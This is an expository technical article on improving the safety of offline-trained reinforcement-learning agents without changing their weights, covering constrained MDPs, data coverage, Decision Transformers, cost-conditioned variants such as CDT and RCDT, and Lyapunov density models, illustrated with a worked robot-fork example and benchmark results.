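# Making offline reinforcement-learning agents safer at deployment without changing their weights

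## Offline-trained agents, safety costs and frozen weights

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from the rewards that follow its actions, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains on a fixed set of logged interactions produced by people or earlier controllers, without trying new actions. This suits fields where a bad experiment is dangerous or expensive. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, gives healthcare, autonomous driving and recommender systems as examples.

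An agent trained offline can be harmless during training and still collide with things once it acts for itself, and by then its owner may be unable to retrain it. Researchers have recently studied how much safer such an agent can become while its weights, the numbers in its neural network that training sets, stay fixed. The operator can still change what the agent reads, how it picks among actions, or whether its chosen action is carried out. For example, *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes Self-Alignment for Safety (SAS), a method in which the agent imagines several futures and then reads selected stretches of them as a prompt.

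### Policies, rewards and costs

At each step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state. The new state depends on the old state and the action, usually with some randomness. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state; in practice it is a neural network. A trajectory is the full record of one run, and its return is the sum of its rewards.

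Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost $c_t$, which records harm or rule-breaking at a step. A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward instead, but then somebody has to decide in advance how many points a collision is worth. Keeping the two numbers apart lets the designer state a limit directly. The standard formalism is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write as

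$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big] \le \kappa .$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory of at most $T$ steps and $\kappa$ is the cost budget. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget.

Versions of the formalism differ. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) allows several kinds of cost, each with its own budget. It also discounts costs, multiplying a cost $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. Han and colleagues discount too. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 500 counts for less than one percent of its original value in the discounted sum, whereas the plain sum above counts it in full. A proof about discounted cost therefore does not directly bound an undiscounted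 score.

In a toy example of the constraint, a robot reaches a fork with three routes, and its owner has logs of 100 earlier runs.

| Route | Logged runs | Reward per run | Runs that hit a hazard (cost 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Long | 40 | 6 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | unknown | unknown |

The simplest way to learn from these logs is behavior cloning, which means copying the actions in them. A perfect copy takes the short route 60 percent of the time and the long route 40 percent. Half of the runs on the short route hit the hazard, so the copy has an expected cost of $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$ and an expected reward of $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 6 = 8.4$.

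Now suppose the budget is 0.20, which the copy exceeds. Of the policies that use only the two logged routes, the best takes the short one 40 percent of the time, for an expected cost of exactly 0.20 and an expected reward of 7.6. That policy solves the constrained problem, but it still sends the robot into the hazard in one run out of five.

### What the logs cover

The logs contain no data about the third route, and no method of training on those 100 runs will change that. For long tasks with many states, theorists make this precise by comparing the states a policy visits with the states the data covers.

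The first ingredient is the occupancy measure, which gives how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later steps discounted. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define it as

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a;\ \pi).$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the values add up to 1. Han and colleagues leave it out, so for $\gamma = 0.99$ their values add up to 100; anyone comparing thresholds between papers needs to watch for this. Given the occupancy measure, the expected discounted cost is a weighted sum,

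$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\, c(s,a),$$

so a cost budget amounts to a limit on where the policy may spend its time. A policy can afford expensive pairs only if it rarely visits them.

The second ingredient is the distribution of the logged data itself, $\mu(s,a)$. The concentrability coefficient of a policy, $C^{\pi}$, is the smallest number that satisfies

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) \le C^{\pi}\, \mu(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

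The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, between how often the policy visits a pair and how often that pair appears in the data. A value of 1 means the policy visits every pair exactly as often as it appears in the data. A large value means the policy visits some pair much more often than it appears in the data, and an infinite value means the policy visits pairs that are absent from the data.

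The fork involves a single decision, so for a policy that always takes one route, the coefficient is one divided by that route's share of the data. Copying the logs gives a coefficient of 1. Always taking the short route gives $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$, always taking the long route gives $1/0.4 = 2.5$, and taking the third route gives infinity. The hazard-free route scores worse than the hazardous one because the coefficient measures familiarity, not harm.

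Some theoretical results assume that the data cover every possible policy well. Che calls this assumption strong and hard to satisfy, since in a game like Go almost any position is reachable under some policy. Logging all actions evenly would satisfy it, but the coverage coefficient and the amount of data needed would then grow with the number of states. A weaker assumption, single-policy coverage, requires only that the data cover the one policy of interest, usually the optimal one. But if the optimal policy's coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that produced the data, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

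Distribution shift is a mismatch between the training data and what the agent meets later. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a widely cited tutorial, identifies the field's key challenge as the shift caused by differences between the learned policy and the one that collected the data. Small differences add up over a long run. A policy that has a one percent chance of departing from the logged behavior at each step will do so at least once in 87 percent of 200-step runs, and it may then be in a state that is not in the logs.

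The environment can also change after logging ends, so friction, obstacles or other hidden conditions at deployment may differ from those in the data. Han and colleagues put most of their emphasis on this problem. Concentrability does not measure such changes, so the long route's coefficient would still be 2.5 even if the route flooded the week after the last logged run.

### How a Decision Transformer acts

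Much of the work on frozen policies uses a type of agent called the Decision Transformer, because its behavior depends heavily on what an operator writes into its input. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, to continue trajectories instead of text.

Each step of a trajectory becomes three tokens (units of input): the return-to-go, the state and the action. The return-to-go is the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the run,

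$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'} .$$

In logged data, this number is known in hindsight. During training, the model reads stretches of $K$ consecutive steps, or $3K$ tokens, and learns to predict each logged action from the tokens up to and including the state in which the agent took it. For continuous actions, such as motor torques, the training loss is the squared error of the prediction. This is supervised learning, and *Decision Titan* (2026) notes that it avoids many of the instabilities of estimating a value function, a network that predicts future return and learns partly from its own predictions.

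At deployment nobody knows the future rewards, so the operator sets a target return. If the target is 10, the model predicts the action that would typically come next in runs that went on to earn 10. If the agent takes that action and receives a reward of 3, the program lowers the target to 7, appends the new state, drops anything older than $K$ steps, and has the model predict the next action. This repeats until the episode ends. Chen and colleagues used a $K$ of 30 for most of their Atari games and 50 for Pong.

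Chen and colleagues tested the Decision Transformer on a small graph, using logs that contained only random walks, with a reward of −1 for every step away from the goal. When they set the target return at each node to the highest possible value, the trained model produced shortest paths. They also compared the Decision Transformer with behavior cloning on only the best-scoring share of the data, with the share tuned in hindsight, and found the two competitive in most environments. The target return thus seems to work largely by selecting part of the logged behavior. This is useful, but it gives little reason to expect sensible actions in situations the logs don't cover.

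At the fork, an ideal Decision Transformer takes the short route when the operator asks for a return of 10 and the long route when the operator asks for 6. Asking for less therefore makes the robot safer without changing its weights, but only because the hazard happens to lie on the route with the higher return. Because the model has no token for safety cost, asking for 6 would send the robot toward the hazard if the short route returned 6 and the long one 10.

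### Three meanings of "safe"

Papers in this area use "safe" for at least three different properties. In the CMDP, a policy is safe if its expected cost is within the budget. Much of control engineering has the stricter requirement that the system never enter an unsafe state. Much of offline reinforcement learning treats staying close to the data as a form of safety, on the reasoning that learned predictions fail in unfamiliar states. The fork, here with a budget of 0.30, distinguishes these properties.

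| What the robot does | Expected cost | Within budget | Never hits the hazard | Stays on logged routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the logs | 0.30 | yes | no | yes |
| Always goes short | 0.50 | no | no | yes |
| Always goes long | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Takes the third route, which happens to be clear | 0 | yes | yes | no |

The fork's cost counts only the hazard, so an agent there cannot avoid every unsafe state and still exceed its cost limit. Real costs often cover more than hazards. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a crop-spraying drone whose cost is battery consumption. Such a drone can go a whole season without crashing and still exceed its energy budget on every flight.

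An expected cost also doesn't show how the harm is distributed across runs. An average of 0.30 per run could come from thirty scrapes of cost 1 in a hundred runs, or from a single accident of cost 30. The average may be the right thing to control for a warehouse robot, but it almost certainly isn't for a surgical robot.

The second row of the table shows a problem for methods that steer agents toward what is familiar from the data. The short route is the most common entry in the logs and also the only known source of harm. If the people or programs that produced the data behaved dangerously, staying close to the data reproduces the danger. SAS is exposed to this problem because it favors regions of high estimated data density but is judged by cost, so it needs an argument that high density goes with low cost.

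### The DSRL datasets and their scoring

Most experiments on offline safe reinforcement learning use DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu and colleagues released with their benchmark. It holds more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks: 21 in Safety Gymnasium, eight similar tasks with shorter episodes in Bullet Safety Gym, and nine in the driving simulator MetaDrive. It is still in use, for example in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

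Ji and colleagues built the Safety Gymnasium suite on the physics simulator MuJoCo. In its Goal tasks, a robot drives to a series of target positions; in Button, it must touch the highlighted button, and in Push, it moves a box. The robot incurs a cost for entering a hazard zone, touching a pillar or knocking a fragile vase. In Circle tasks, it earns reward for moving along a circle, but parts of the circle lie beyond walls it must not cross. In the Velocity tasks, a simulated body such as the two-legged Walker2d earns reward for speed, and the cost also depends on speed. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) explains that each task's name combines the agent, the task and the difficulty, so CarGoal2 is the car robot on the harder Goal task.

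Liu and colleagues built DSRL by training a range of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms under many different cost budgets, pooling the trajectories, and thinning out those that clustered at similar total reward and cost. The resulting data is more varied than most logs of real operations would be. How common a behavior is in DSRL also partly reflects this thinning, which matters for methods that treat high density as a sign of safety. To test methods under worse coverage, the package includes filters that remove data. One discards the higher-reward half of the low-cost trajectories, leaving what Liu and colleagues call a "tempting" dataset, in which high reward mostly comes with high cost.

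Costs differ in scale from task to task, so the benchmark divides by the budget. If $C_\pi$ is the episode cost of policy $\pi$, its normalized cost is

$$C_{\text{normalized}} = \frac{C_{\pi} + \epsilon}{\kappa + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero when the budget is zero. A value of 1 means that the agent spent exactly its budget, and the benchmark counts an agent as safe on a task if its average does not exceed 1. Reward gets a similar rescaling, between the lowest and highest returns on record for the task.

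Liu and colleagues average each method's results over three budgets (20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gymnasium; 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators), three random seeds and 20 evaluation episodes. An agent that incurs a cost of 30 in every Safety Gymnasium episode, whatever its budget, would have normalized costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. These average 0.875, so the table would mark the agent as safe even though it exceeds the tightest budget by half in every episode. A score below 1 is therefore evidence of safety only in the first sense, and only in a fairly loose form.

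The benchmark's two simplest baselines show how much depends on the data. One clones all the trajectories, and the other clones only those that stayed within the budget.

| Simulator | Clone everything: reward | Clone everything: cost | Clone safe runs only: reward | Clone safe runs only: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium | 0.46 | 3.03 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Bullet Safety Gym | 0.64 | 3.36 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
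| MetaDrive | 0.42 | 2.06 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

An agent trained to copy all the runs in the dataset incurs safety costs two to three times the budget. Training a second agent to copy only the safe runs brings average costs below the threshold of 1 but reduces reward, by more than half in MetaDrive. Liu and colleagues write that this second agent stays below the threshold on all tasks, but in their full results its cost exceeds 1 on seven of the 38, including 3.38 on CarCircle2 and 3.25 on one driving task.

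The fork example illustrates one way this can happen. If the 30 runs that hit the hazard are deleted, 70 remain, and 30 of those took the short route and avoided the hazard by luck. An agent cloned from those 70 runs would take the short route 43 percent of the time. Its expected cost would be about 0.21, which exceeds a budget of 0.20, even though none of its training runs hit the hazard. Filtering by outcome removes the accidents but keeps the behavior that led to them. It is hard to say whether this kind of luck explains the seven misses, since ordinary copying errors would produce them too.

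Scores from different simulators are also hard to compare. Liu and colleagues noticed that many methods fail the Circle tasks in Safety Gymnasium but pass the almost identical ones in Bullet Safety Gym. They attribute the difference to Safety Gymnasium's longer episodes and shorter simulation steps.

### Alignment without parameter updates

In the language-model literature that Han and colleagues draw on, self-alignment means that a model adapts to a new objective without human supervision by generating its own instruction-like prompts. In control, alignment without parameter updates means only that a trained policy's behavior is brought closer to a safety requirement while its weights stay fixed throughout deployment.

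This leaves four places to intervene. The operator can change the input, such as the target return or the stretch of history given to the model. The operator can also change the sampling, either by drawing several candidate actions instead of one or by making unlikely actions even rarer. A separate rule can choose among the candidates, and a final filter can override the chosen action before it takes effect. Memory may change under this definition because it is not part of the weights. For example, a Decision Transformer's target return falls after every reward, and a running total of cost rises during an episode.

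Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, give three reasons for accepting such a restriction: the operator may lack access to the training data, retraining may cost too much, or the policy may have passed an approval process that any change would reopen. Their restriction is stricter than the definition above because it also rules out new interaction and data collection at deployment.

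Aviation already faces the approval problem. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has extended its draft technical guidance on AI to reinforcement learning. In a statement in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency describes its framework as "preventing adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems" for now. In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA lists model updates among the changes to which AI systems may be sensitive.

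Freezing the weights does not extend a policy's existing approval to the same policy with a new prompt. Regulators care about behavior, and the prompt is meant to make the policy behave differently from the version that passed the tests. Frozen weights do make it easier to establish what has changed, and they let the operator return to the approved system by removing the prompt.

Two recent methods come close to the definition but fall outside it. *Test-time Adapted Reinforcement Learning with Action Entropy Regularization* (Xu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) presents TARL, which adjusts an offline-trained agent as it runs. Without using rewards, TARL updates the network to make its action choices less uncertain, and a penalty keeps the adjusted policy close to the original. It updates only the parameters of the normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network. On one locomotion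 task, its return was 13.6 percent higher than that of CQL, a standard offline method. The paper's lay summary accurately describes this as adaptation "without costly retraining", but a small part of the network still changes during use, so the policy that is running is no longer the one that was approved.

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) takes a trained policy that earns high reward and trains it further to make it safer. It needs a small set of trajectories sorted into preferred (low safety cost) and dispreferred (high safety cost). For each action in a preferred trajectory, the method samples an alternative from the current policy and trains the network to favor the logged action, with an extra term to preserve the policy's original skill. The paper reports 60 to 92 percent fewer constraint violations and catastrophic failures. This is a good option for an owner who can train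 the policy, but it doesn't help the operators Hossain and colleagues have in mind, because it needs trajectory data and further training, and produces a new policy that someone would have to validate.

Other methods meet the definition but still require a lot of work in advance. Chemingui and colleagues train a network with several output heads, each with a different tradeoff between reward and cost, and two critics, networks that estimate future reward and future cost. At deployment, the system only switches between heads, with no further learning. But the approach requires two full runs of an offline learning algorithm and data with cost labels, and someone who has only a finished single-headed policy cannot use it as it stands. Hossain and colleagues leave the existing policy unchanged but train a second network beside it to express the new goal. To imagine future states, the SAS agent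 needs a world model, a learned predictor of the next state, which Han and colleagues train as part of the agent. They describe SAS as working "without additional training", meaning no training after that point.

None of these methods changes the policy's weights at deployment. For someone who already has a frozen policy, the main practical difference is what each method needs beforehand: cost labels, a critic, a world model, or a policy built from the start to take instructions.

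## Giving the policy a cost budget as input

The operator of a Decision Transformer sets only a target return. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) added a target cost. The operator of their agent, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), can tighten or loosen a safety limit by changing this one number in the input. Han and colleagues later used CDT as a base for SAS, and Chemingui and colleagues compared their head-switching method with it.

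### How CDT keeps track of its budget

In CDT, each step of a trajectory becomes four tokens instead of three. The new one is the cost-to-go, the sum of all costs from that step to the end of the run. From the logs, the model learns which actions people or programs took in runs that went on to earn a certain return at a certain cost. At deployment the operator sets both numbers, and the program counts the cost down in the same way as the return:

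$$\hat{C}_{t+1} = \hat{C}_t - c_t .$$

CDT can subtract costs from the budget only if they are measured while the agent runs. Methods that adapt to costs observed during deployment have the same requirement. The published procedure also doesn't stop the remaining budget at zero, so an agent that exceeds its budget will receive a negative value as input, which never occurs in its training data.

The operator's requested return and cost budget can conflict. Suppose the operator asks for a return of 80 within a cost of 10, but no logged run within that cost earned more than 60. Liu and colleagues prepare the model for such requests by adding relabelled runs to the training data. They draw a cost at random between the lowest and highest in the data, and pair it with a higher return than any logged run achieved within that cost. Then they take the best logged run within that cost and shift its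 tokens to match the request. If that run earned 60 at a cost of 8, they add 20 to each of its return tokens and 2 to each of its cost tokens, and leave its actions unchanged. The model thus learns to stay within the budget when it can't also reach the requested return. The random draws also cover budgets that fall between the costs of the logged runs.

Unlike the original Decision Transformer, CDT also outputs a probability distribution over actions, and its training loss includes a small bonus for keeping that distribution spread out. Liu and colleagues tested these choices on five Bullet Safety Gym tasks with a budget of 10 and rewards on a scale of roughly 0 to 100.

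| Agent | Average reward | Average normalized cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer plus a cost token | 86.4 | 4.42 |
| CDT with a single predicted action | 86.0 | 4.55 |
| CDT without relabelled runs | 85.0 | 1.54 |
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 |
| Cloning safe runs only | 71.0 | 0.39 |

A cost token alone does not make an agent safe. One task, Car-Run, accounts for much of the two highest average costs, with costs of 11.8 and 17.5 times the budget. Leaving out the relabelled runs has a more consistent effect, putting CDT over budget on all five tasks.

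### Changing the budget after training

Liu and colleagues then held the target return fixed and varied the target cost, without retraining. Within the range of costs in the data, CDT's actual cost rose and fell with the target and stayed below it. When they set the target above the highest cost in the data, the actual cost levelled off. They ran the same test on a simpler policy that takes the current state and the episode's total cost budget as input. When the budget exceeded the data's maximum, this policy's cost rose sharply on Car-Run and its reward fell on the other tasks.

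Levelling off is a harmless failure, but other conditioned policies do worse. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that performance tends to follow the target return up to about the best return in the data, then drops sharply for higher targets. How badly a policy fails at those targets depends on the data and the network's architecture.

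An operator worried about safety will more often want a budget that most of the data would exceed. *SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2023) tested such budgets with a related agent. The agent reads the remaining budget and the original limit, proposes 128 target returns, and draws one action for each. A second network, a critic trained on the logs, predicts the future cost of each action. The agent discards the actions predicted to exceed the remaining budget and, from the rest, takes the one with the highest target return.

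Zhang and colleagues tested SaFormer on three simulated walking and running robots, defining cost as the total torque applied to the joints. They set the limits at the 10th, 20th, 30th and 50th percentiles of the costs in each dataset, so only a tenth of the logged runs would have met the strictest limit. The paper highlights the results on the three datasets for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, where SaFormer met 11 of the 12 limits. Across all nine datasets, it met only 26 of 36, including all nine at the 50th percentile but just four of nine at the 10th. The largest absolute overshoot was on a Walker2d dataset, where the cost was 3,039 against a limit of 1,877.

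Much of SaFormer's success comes from the critic rather than from the budget tokens. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests at the three looser percentiles with the critic switched off, the agent met 5 of 27 limits, compared with 22 when it was on.

SaFormer was also tested with cost limits below any cost in its training data. After the lowest-cost runs were removed from one HalfCheetah dataset, limits between 3,700 and 3,900 produced costs between 4,046 and 4,164. Lowering the limit reduced the cost, but never enough to meet the limit. SaFormer met these limits only after further training on 200 new trajectories, which changes the weights and requires new trials.

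### RCDT: putting a price on predicted cost

CDT's training treats return and cost alike, as numbers to match. An operator wants as much return as possible, however, and cares about cost only as a ceiling. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make this criticism and propose a successor, the Return-Cost Regularized Constrained Decision Transformer (RCDT). It keeps CDT's tokens and its countdown but trains the network with a different loss:

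$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\tau}\sum_{t} W_\tau \log \pi(a_t \mid x_t)\; -\; \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_t,a)\big]\; +\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[C(s_t,a)\big].$$

Here $x_t$ stands for everything the model reads at step $t$. The first term trains the model to copy logged actions, as in CDT, except that each run has a weight $W_\tau$. The weight grows with the run's return and shrinks as its cost passes a reference level:

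$$W_\tau = e^{\alpha R(\tau)} \cdot \text{sigmoid}\big(\gamma\,(c_{\text{lim}} - C(\tau))\big).$$

The other two terms use critics that estimate the future reward $Q$ and future cost $C$ of actions drawn from the current policy. The coefficient $\lambda$ acts as a price on predicted cost, and it changes during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \beta\,(\hat{J}_C - \kappa_0)\big),$$

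where $\hat{J}_C$ is the policy's average predicted cost. If that average is above $\kappa_0$, the price goes up; if it is below, the price comes down. Constrained optimization has long used this device, under the name of a Lagrange multiplier, to enforce a fixed limit. RCDT uses it more loosely. Bai and colleagues set $\kappa_0$ to 10 in every experiment, while the operator's actual budget still enters through the cost token. At deployment the critics are no longer needed, and the transformer acts alone.

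Bai and colleagues compared the two agents on 34 DSRL tasks, with one network per task serving all three of the benchmark's budgets.

| Simulator | CDT: reward | CDT: cost | CDT: tasks within budget | RCDT: reward | RCDT: cost | RCDT: tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium | 0.55 | 1.09 | 9 of 17 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 13 of 17 |
| Bullet Safety Gym | 0.61 | 0.77 | 7 of 8 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 7 of 8 |
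| MetaDrive | 0.40 | 0.95 | 7 of 9 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 9 of 9 |

RCDT stays within budget on 29 tasks and CDT on 23, and RCDT also earns a higher average reward in every simulator. Five of those 29 passes are narrow, with a normalized cost of 0.98 or 0.99. Since each score averages over three budgets, some of those agents probably exceed the tightest budget. RCDT still fails on some of the tasks that CDT fails, including CarCircle2, where its cost is 2.46 times the budget. TraC, the trajectory-classification method, stays within budget on 30 tasks in the same comparison, but it earns less reward than RCDT on average, and Bai and colleagues had to train it separately for each budget.

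RCDT's cost rose less than CDT's when the data got worse. With only the lowest-reward 60 percent of runs on the HalfCheetah velocity task, CDT's cost rose to 1.64 times the budget and RCDT's to 0.75. It is less clear which part of RCDT accounts for its advantage. Bai and colleagues removed components one at a time on three velocity tasks. Removing the cost penalty raised the cost on all three, for example from 0.46 to 0.82 for the Swimmer robot. But plain CDT was already within budget on those tasks, so the experiment doesn't explain the six tasks that only RCDT passes.

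### Conditioning on a lucky outcome

In the fork example, 30 of the 70 zero-cost runs took the short route and were lucky. An ideal CDT, trained on unlimited data in these proportions, would learn from those 30 as examples of how to achieve zero cost.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general formula for return targets, and Bai and colleagues extend it to pairs of return and cost. If $\beta$ is the policy that produced the logs and $z$ is the requested outcome, the ideal conditioned policy is

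$$\pi(a \mid s, z) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(z \mid s, a)}{P(z \mid s)} .$$

The policy takes each action as often as it appears in the logs, weighted by how often that action led to the requested outcome. When the requested cost is zero, the policy takes the short route with probability $0.6 \times 0.5 / 0.7 \approx 0.43$. An agent cloned from only the safe runs would take it with the same probability, because conditioning on an outcome amounts to filtering the data by it.

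| Request | Chance of taking the short route | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (copy the logs) | 0.60 | 8.4 | 0.30 |
| Cost 0 | 0.43 | 7.7 | 0.21 |
| Return 10 and cost 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Return 6 and cost 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

In the table, the robot is most dangerous when it is asked for a return of 10 at zero cost. The only logged runs that match this request took the short route and happened to miss the hazard. The robot therefore always takes the short route and hits the hazard half the time, which makes it more dangerous than a robot that copies the logs with no safety instruction.

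The budget of 0.20 from the earlier example is also hard to express as a cost token, because it is an average over many runs and the token describes a single run. Every run at the fork has a cost of either 0 or 1, so none matches 0.20. CDT's relabelling would supply a match by attaching a target of 0.20 to the highest-earning run within that budget, which is a short run that happened to have a cost of 0.

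Liu and colleagues' analysis assumes that a policy can reliably reproduce every logged trajectory, which rules out lucky runs, and their code filters out rare runs with unusually high return and low cost. The filter helps when lucky runs are rare, but at the fork they are 30 percent of the data. RCDT's weights increase their influence further. A lucky short run and a long run have the same cost, but the short run's return is 4 higher, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ (an illustrative value) it gets about 1.5 times as much weight.

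### When conditioning works

More data does not fix this problem. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate it with a gambling task in which one action always pays 1 and two others pay random amounts that lose money on average. A policy given a target return of 1 still gambles a third of the time, because some gambles in the data paid exactly 1, and it loses 0.17 on average. Paster et al. also trained a Decision Transformer to play a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, and it did no better with all 5 million steps of data than with 5 percent of them.

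Paster and colleagues prove that an ideal policy of this kind reliably achieves a requested outcome if and only if knowing that a logged run had that outcome gives no extra information about how chance events in the run turned out. The outcome "took the long route" meets this condition, but "had zero cost" does not, because a short run with zero cost is one where the hazard happened not to strike.

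Brandfonbrener and colleagues allow for small amounts of chance and bound the damage. They make three assumptions:

- Coverage: from every starting state, the logged policy achieves the requested return with probability at least $\alpha_f$.
- Near-determinism: at each step, the reward and next state differ from their usual values with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
- Consistency: the target falls by exactly the reward received, as it does in a Decision Transformer.

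With rewards between 0 and 1 and runs of $H$ steps, the average return then falls short of the request by at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f} + 2\right)H^2 .$$

In the fork example, suppose each run earns a reward of 1 if it avoids the hazard and 0 otherwise, and we request a return of 1. Then $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\alpha_f = 0.7$ and $H = 1$, so the bound is 1.71. This is useless because the shortfall cannot exceed 1, and its true value is 0.21. If the hazard struck only one short run in a hundred, the bound would be a useful 0.03. For long tasks, however, the bound can be useless even when surprises are rare. Over 200 steps, a one percent chance of an unexpected outcome at each step gives a bound of at least 1,200, but the shortfall cannot exceed 200.

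Bai and colleagues extend the theorem to cost. Coverage now means the chance that a logged run matches both the requested return and the requested cost. Safe runs with high returns are often scarce, so this chance can be very small for the requests operators most want to make. Their cost inequality, as printed, limits how far the agent's cost can fall below the target, but safety requires a limit on how far it can exceed the target. For costs between 0 and 1, applying their return bound to a reward of one minus the cost gives such a limit, but it has the same weakness over long runs.

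When nothing is random, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the bound guarantees the requested return, but only if the logs contain whole runs that achieved it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task in which the logs cover every individual step well, yet learning to beat the logged policy takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ runs, or ten billion for 20 steps. Similarly, each step of a safe route could be common in the logs even if no single run was safe from start to finish.

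Brandfonbrener and colleagues point to dynamic programming, an existing method that estimates the value of individual steps and can join good parts of different runs, though they find that current deep-learning versions are often unstable. Paster and colleagues propose ESPER, which changes the labels in the training data. One network sorts the runs into clusters, and an opposing loss penalizes it if the cluster label helps to predict the environment's next state. This pushes the clusters to reflect the agent's actions rather than its luck. ESPER then labels each run with its cluster's average return and trains an ordinary conditioned policy on those labels. In 2048 it won about 81 percent of games at its best target, against 57 percent for the Decision Transformer. The method depends on a decent model of the environment, and its results can vary with the clustering.

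Paster and colleagues tested ESPER only on returns, but the same idea applies to cost. At the fork, ESPER with ideal clusters would label every short run with a cost of 0.5 and every long run with a cost of 0, so a policy asked for zero cost would always take the long route. However, ESPER must assign these labels before training, so it cannot repair a CDT that is already frozen.

Cost critics partly address the same problem, because they also average over luck. SaFormer's critic learns by minimizing squared error, so with enough data it would predict a cost of 0.5 for the short route. Under a budget of 0.20, it would reject that route and leave the long one. RCDT's penalty also relies on an average cost, so it counteracts RCDT's trajectory weights. Which has more effect at the fork depends on the settings. The published scores are weak evidence on this point because, as Paster and colleagues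 note, standard locomotion tasks are close to deterministic. RCDT's largest gain over CDT came in MetaDrive, where other traffic makes outcomes less predictable, but Bai and colleagues did not test RCDT's components separately there.

The owner of a frozen CDT can still choose the request carefully. At the fork, asking for a return of 6 and a cost of 0 always sends the robot down the long route. But to know this is the safe request, the owner would have to group the logs by route and average the costs, which is what a cost critic estimates.

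## Lyapunov density models: staying where the data is dense

A cost critic can only learn from logs that record the cost of each step. Many logs don't, but any log shows which states and actions were common. In *Lyapunov Density Models*, Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) use this information to keep an agent where the data is dense, because learned models and policies are unreliable elsewhere.

The simplest way to keep an agent where the data is dense is to estimate the density $P(s,a)$ of the logged data and forbid any action whose density is below a threshold $c$. However, an allowed action can lead to a state where every action is forbidden. In the following example, $c = 0.1$ and the agent has two options.

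| Action | Density now | Lowest density later, if the agent acts as well as possible | Energy now | LDM value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.61 |

The energy is $-\log P(s,a)$, using the natural logarithm, so unfamiliar actions have high energy and the threshold of 0.1 becomes an upper limit of 2.30. Both actions pass a density check, which uses only the current energy. A Lyapunov density model (LDM) gives the highest energy the agent must meet from now on, even if it then acts to keep the energy as low as possible. Only action 2 keeps that value within the limit.

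In *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, a plain-language account of the work, Kang (2022) compares the density check to a drone that looks for obstacles only one step ahead. The drone flies straight at a tree, and by the time the check fails, it is too late to turn. Kang calls the states just before the crash "irrecoverable". Nothing has gone wrong in them yet, but every possible continuation leads to a crash.

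### Lyapunov functions and invariant sets

Control engineers deal with irrecoverable states by doing the long-range calculation in advance and storing the result in a function. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which gives each state of a system a number that is zero at a resting point, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves. For a marble rolling in a bowl, this number can be its total energy. Friction can only reduce that energy, so we know without computing the marble's path that it will never leave the bowl if it starts with too little energy to reach the rim.

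When a controller chooses the actions, it is enough that some action keeps the number from rising. If $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$, a control Lyapunov function $W$ must satisfy

$$W(s) \ge W(f(s,a)) \quad \text{for at least one action } a \text{ in every state } s.$$

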